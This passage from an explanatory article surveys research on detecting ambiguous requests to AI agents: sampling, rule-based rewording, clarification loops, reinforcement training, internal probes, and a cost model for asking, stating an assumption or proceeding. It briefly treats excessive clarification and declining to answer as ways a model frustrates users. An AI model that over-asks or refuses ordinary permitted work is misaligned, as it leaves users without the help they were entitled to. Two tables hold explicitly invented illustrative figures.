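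When a request is ambiguous, extra samples from a model often repeat the same reading. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) tested a small Qwen model on database requests such as "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers. Ten samples never covered all the valid readings of an ambiguous request. On ambiguous questions about a passage, ten samples covered all the readings 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.6% for a single sample.

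Checking answers against a second model may catch more misreadings than taking extra samples from the first. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. Models could share misreadings of colliding words more often than this, because most large models were trained on far more English than Dutch and may share a preference for the English meaning.

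### Changing the request slightly

If a request is ambiguous, a small change in its wording may tip the model towards the other meaning. Chen and colleagues use this to detect ambiguity, while avoiding paraphrases that settle the meaning in advance. They change the text by fixed rules that work without understanding it:

1. Apply each rule to get a set of variants. The rules replace a word with a synonym from WordNet (an English dictionary database), expand or contract forms such as "who's", add an opening such as "Hey so", or turn "who" into "which person".
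2. Collect the model's answers to the original question and to every variant.
3. Put all the answers together and measure how much they disagree.

Another version of the method uses the model's internal signals to choose which words to change. The table compares both with simpler methods.

| Method | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking whether the question is ambiguous | 0.488 | 0.531 | 0.575 |
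| Repeated sampling, semantic entropy | 0.534 | 0.578 | 0.540 |
| Changes by fixed rules | 0.641 | 0.621 | 0.635 |
| Changes to words chosen by internal signals | 0.620 | 0.629 | 0.613 |

*AUROC for detecting ambiguous questions, averaged over two sets of text questions and two sets of questions about images, from Chen and colleagues. The models had between 3 and 27 billion parameters, and the Llama column includes a different model for images.*

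The changes beat the simpler methods, but the scores are still low. On the text questions alone, the fixed rules scored between 0.50 and 0.65. They helped least when each question came with a Wikipedia passage, perhaps because a long passage pushes a model towards one reading however the question is worded. Agents often work with long documents, so they could have the same problem.

Chen and colleagues also examined the fixed rules' mistakes with Gemma on one set of image questions. With the best threshold for this set, the detector found 376 of 540 ambiguous questions and wrongly flagged 46 of 180 clear ones. Almost all the ambiguous questions it missed had an unclear referent. In 69 of these, the model gave at most two different answers across all variants, so it had largely settled on one referent regardless of the wording.

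A test for collisions would have to drop the synonym rule. The rule is meant to keep an ambiguous question ambiguous, but it relies on WordNet, which covers only English. It might replace "brand" with "make", which removes the Dutch meaning and leaves no collision to detect. The researchers acknowledge that other languages would need new rules.

A rule designed for collisions could keep the suspect word and change the language around it, for example by opening the message with "Hoi" instead of "Hi". If the model then sent a different file, its reading of "brand" would depend on the language of the greeting. Nobody seems to have tried this.

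### Going from answers to clarified questions and back

Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, try to find every answer that a model could give to an ambiguous question. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?". The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. Their method, CircleClar, has four steps:

1. Ask the model six times to list all plausible answers.
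2. For each answer, have the model write a clarified question that leads only to that answer, such as one that names the 1967 film.
3. Ask each clarified question ten times.
4. Keep an answer if it is the most frequent result and comes back at least 60% of the time.

The model should decline to answer if no answers are left, give the answer if one is left, and ask the user if two or more are left. Two candidate answers require 28 calls to the model (six for the lists, two for the clarified questions and twenty for the new answers), plus a few to group answers that mean the same.

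The researchers tested CircleClar on 100 ambiguous questions whose answers they had checked by hand. With GPT-5.5, on average 81% of the answers it kept were valid, and it found 68% of the answers the model could give when someone spelled the question out. CircleClar had the best combined score in seven of twelve pairings of model and test, and it helped smaller models most. But with GPT-5.5 on the hand-checked questions, an earlier method that generates clarifications first scored 77.9, compared with 68.9 for CircleClar.

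Tang and colleagues note that the method can't find a reading the model never proposes, and that it accepts errors the model makes consistently. In the manager's case, the only reading the model proposes might be to send the logo rules. Its clarified request would be "send everyone the rules for using our logo", which would lead back to the logo rules every time. CircleClar would then report one answer and signal the model to proceed.

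The researchers also distinguish the ambiguity of a question from the part of it that a particular model can recognize. For a model that has never learned the Dutch word "brand", the request has only one meaning, so by their definition the model is right to answer without asking, even if it misreads what the manager meant.

Step 1 might work better if it asked for the meanings of each important word in every language the user works in. This is untested, but models are better at recognising false friends when asked about them, as GPT-5.4 showed with Arabic and Hebrew pairs, so asking might bring up the missing reading.

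### Training a model to list readings with their answers

Saparina and Lapata trained a model to give several answers at once, each with its interpretation of the request. For the request about film budgets, it would write one database query for "the budget applies to both genres" and another for "the budget applies only to thrillers". The user can then pick the right one.

They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training favours those that earn a high reward. The reward depends on whether the request is ambiguous:

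- For an ambiguous request, it is the share of the valid answers that the model found. A model that finds two of three gets 2/3.
- For a clear request, it is the share of the model's answers that are correct. A model that gives the right answer and one needless alternative gets 1/2.

The training data therefore only has to contain the valid answers, without any explanation of the readings. When trained on three ambiguous examples for every clear one, the model found all the readings of 74.1% of the ambiguous database requests, compared with 9.2% without this adjustment, when clear examples dominated the training.

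| Model | All readings found | Listed answers that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B after training | 74.1 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3 4B before training | 3.8 | 30.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 16.0 | 45.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.5 | 51.8 |

*Results on ambiguous database requests, in percent, from Saparina and Lapata.*

The comparison favours the small model because it had trained on about a thousand ambiguous requests of the same kind, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini had only instructions. On a different set of database requests, not used in its training, the small model found all the readings 49.1% of the time. A Qwen model almost 60 times larger reached 38.2% with instructions alone. The training seems to teach something general, but the small model's advantage is much smaller on unfamiliar requests.

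The method also produces needless alternatives. On clear questions about a passage, only 41% of the answers the trained model listed were right, no better than before training. Saparina and Lapata argue that listing too many interpretations is safer than silently choosing one. But a user who constantly sees irrelevant alternatives may stop reading them.

This method seems the best suited to collisions, because the model lists each reading and the user chooses. The researchers' data covers grammar, unclear references and vague descriptions, but no words with different meanings in two languages. Training a model to handle collisions would require requests built around such words. It is unclear whether the model would then learn to check for meanings in a second language in general or just memorize the words in its training data.

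### Looking inside the model

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's internal states. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a probe to detect ambiguous questions. They ran ambiguous and clear questions through three models with seven or eight billion parameters and averaged the internal states over all the words of each question. They trained the probe on 400 questions of each kind and tested it on 1,000 more of each.

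The probe was right for 90.7% to 97.1% of the questions. A probe using only the one to three most informative numbers in the internal state did almost as well. Those numbers also influenced what the models did. When the researchers changed three of them in Llama 3.1 8B, the model declined to answer or asked for clarification on 52% of a set of ambiguous questions that it had previously answered directly.

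These are by far the best detection scores for any method here, but the test was easier than it looks because most of the clear questions were the ambiguous ones with details added. For example, adding "in Russia" made "Who was the president in 1989?" clear. A probe could score well by detecting whether a question contains enough names and dates. Zhang and colleagues' probes also correctly classified 89% to 98% of 1,000 ordinary trivia questions as clear, so they don't depend entirely on such pairs.

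*Structured but Silent* (2026) describes similar probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B got every part of the prediction right on 94.0% of ordinary requests, but on only 60.5% of requests written with misleading cues. A collision is also a misleading cue. "Send everyone the brand protocol" looks like a complete, ordinary English sentence, so a probe that checks for missing details would probably not flag it.

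A probe that detects errors rather than ambiguity could in principle flag a misreading directly. Tan and colleagues tested such probes on self-consistent errors. When they trained a probe on one set of questions and tested it on another, its AUROC was 0.69–0.79, far better than that of repeated sampling. Adding the internal states of a second model that read the same question and answer raised the AUROC to 0.79–0.88.

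For a known collision, a developer could train a more specific probe to distinguish the model's internal states for "brand" in clearly Dutch sentences from those in clearly English ones, then use it to classify the word in the manager's request. The logit lens could serve as a cross-check. This approach would show which meaning the model had assigned to the word, but not whether that meaning was correct. It also requires access to the model's internal states, which most commercial providers don't give.

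### A substitution test

A tester who knows what a request is supposed to mean can replace the suspect word with words that have only one of its meanings. The following test is an illustration with invented results. The tester gives an agent a folder containing a fire plan and a set of logo rules, and a mail program that records messages without sending them. The agent then gets the manager's request 20 times as written, 20 times with "fire" instead of "brand", and 20 times with "trademark" instead. The tester counts how often the agent tries to send each file.

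| Request | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brand protocol" (as written) | 14 logo rules, 6 fire plan | 20 logo rules | 20 fire plan |
| "fire protocol" | 20 fire plan | 20 fire plan | 20 fire plan |
| "trademark protocol" | 20 logo rules | 20 logo rules | 20 logo rules |
| Entropy as written | 0.88 bits | 0 | 0 |

*Invented results, for illustration only.*

For Model A, the entropy is −(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3) = 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bits, a clear sign that its interpretation varies between runs. Models B and C both have an entropy of zero, although B is always wrong and C is always right. Only the comparison with "fire protocol", the wording with the intended meaning, distinguishes them. Model B's action differed from the intended one in all 20 runs, and Model C's in none.

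The other wordings also serve as controls. If an agent sent the logo rules even for "fire protocol", the cause would be something other than the word "brand", such as a badly named file. Testing more than one synonym for each meaning helps, because a word like "fire" could itself change an agent's behaviour, for example by making it treat the message as an emergency.

Twenty runs are enough to find a frequent error but not to rule out a rare one. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in 20 independent runs is (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5% when

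p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

A model that makes no errors in 20 runs could still misread the request almost 14% of the time, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit below 1% takes 299 runs without an error. Even then, the result applies only to this request, these files and this model.

Even if nobody knows what the writer meant, the test can show whether the ambiguity matters. There is good reason to ask if the two synonyms lead to different actions, but no need if they lead to the same one, for instance because the folder contains only one protocol. Sixty trial runs are excessive for a single message but could be worthwhile for an instruction that a firm uses every day.

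A larger version of the test could measure how often models misread collisions in general. It could use the English–Spanish, English–French and English–German word pairs that Tanwar and colleagues have released with meanings and example sentences. Testers would still have to pick out the pairs with identical spelling, write requests around them and create files for an agent to act on.

### Asking, stating an assumption or proceeding

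An agent that suspects an ambiguity can ask the user, state its assumption and carry on, or carry on without comment. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) lists both excessive clarification and misinterpretation among the ways a model can frustrate its users. But *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agent safety, treats it as unsafe to change anything outside the conversation before the intended action, its target and its scope are clear.

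A rough calculation can help to decide between them. Let p be the probability that the agent's reading is wrong, L the cost of an error that nobody notices in time, and c the cost of interrupting the user. If the agent states its assumption, let r be the cost of reading it, d the chance that the user notices a wrong one, and F the cost of putting it right. If the user's reply always settles the meaning, the expected costs are

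- asking: c
- stating an assumption and proceeding: r + p[dF + (1 − d)L]
- proceeding silently: pL

Suppose that p is 5%, that answering a question takes the user one minute, that reading an assumption takes a tenth of a minute, and that the user notices a wrong assumption 80% of the time. The best choice then depends on the action:

| Action | L | F | Ask | State assumption | Proceed silently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
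| Search a folder | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.13 | **0.05** |
| Draft a message | 5 | 1 | 1 | **0.19** | 0.25 |
| Send a message to all staff | 2,000 | 200 | **1** | 28.1 | 100 |

*Costs in minutes, with the lowest expected cost in bold. Invented values, for illustration only.*

Stating an assumption works best when the user can still correct it easily. Once a message has gone to all staff, a user who notices the mistake still has to deal with its effects. For such a message, asking first takes less work on average than proceeding silently whenever the chance of a misreading is above 1 in 2,000.

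The estimate of p is unreliable because a model that detects only one meaning will set p close to zero and proceed. Su and Cardie also found that models rarely ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. For actions with serious consequences, it is therefore safer if the decision to ask does not depend on the model's estimate of p. A developer could require confirmation for every message to all staff, or whenever a request contains a word from a list of known collisions. The agent should show the first page of the file when it asks for confirmation.

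The form of the question also matters. An open question such as "What do you mean by 'brand protocol'?" may puzzle a manager who sees nothing unclear in the phrase. Using ambiguous database requests, Saparina and Lapata compared open questions with a list of possible readings, with a language model playing the user. The list covered all the readings in 74.1% of cases, while the best version with open questions did so in 63.4%. Some of the open questions asked about the wrong part of the request.
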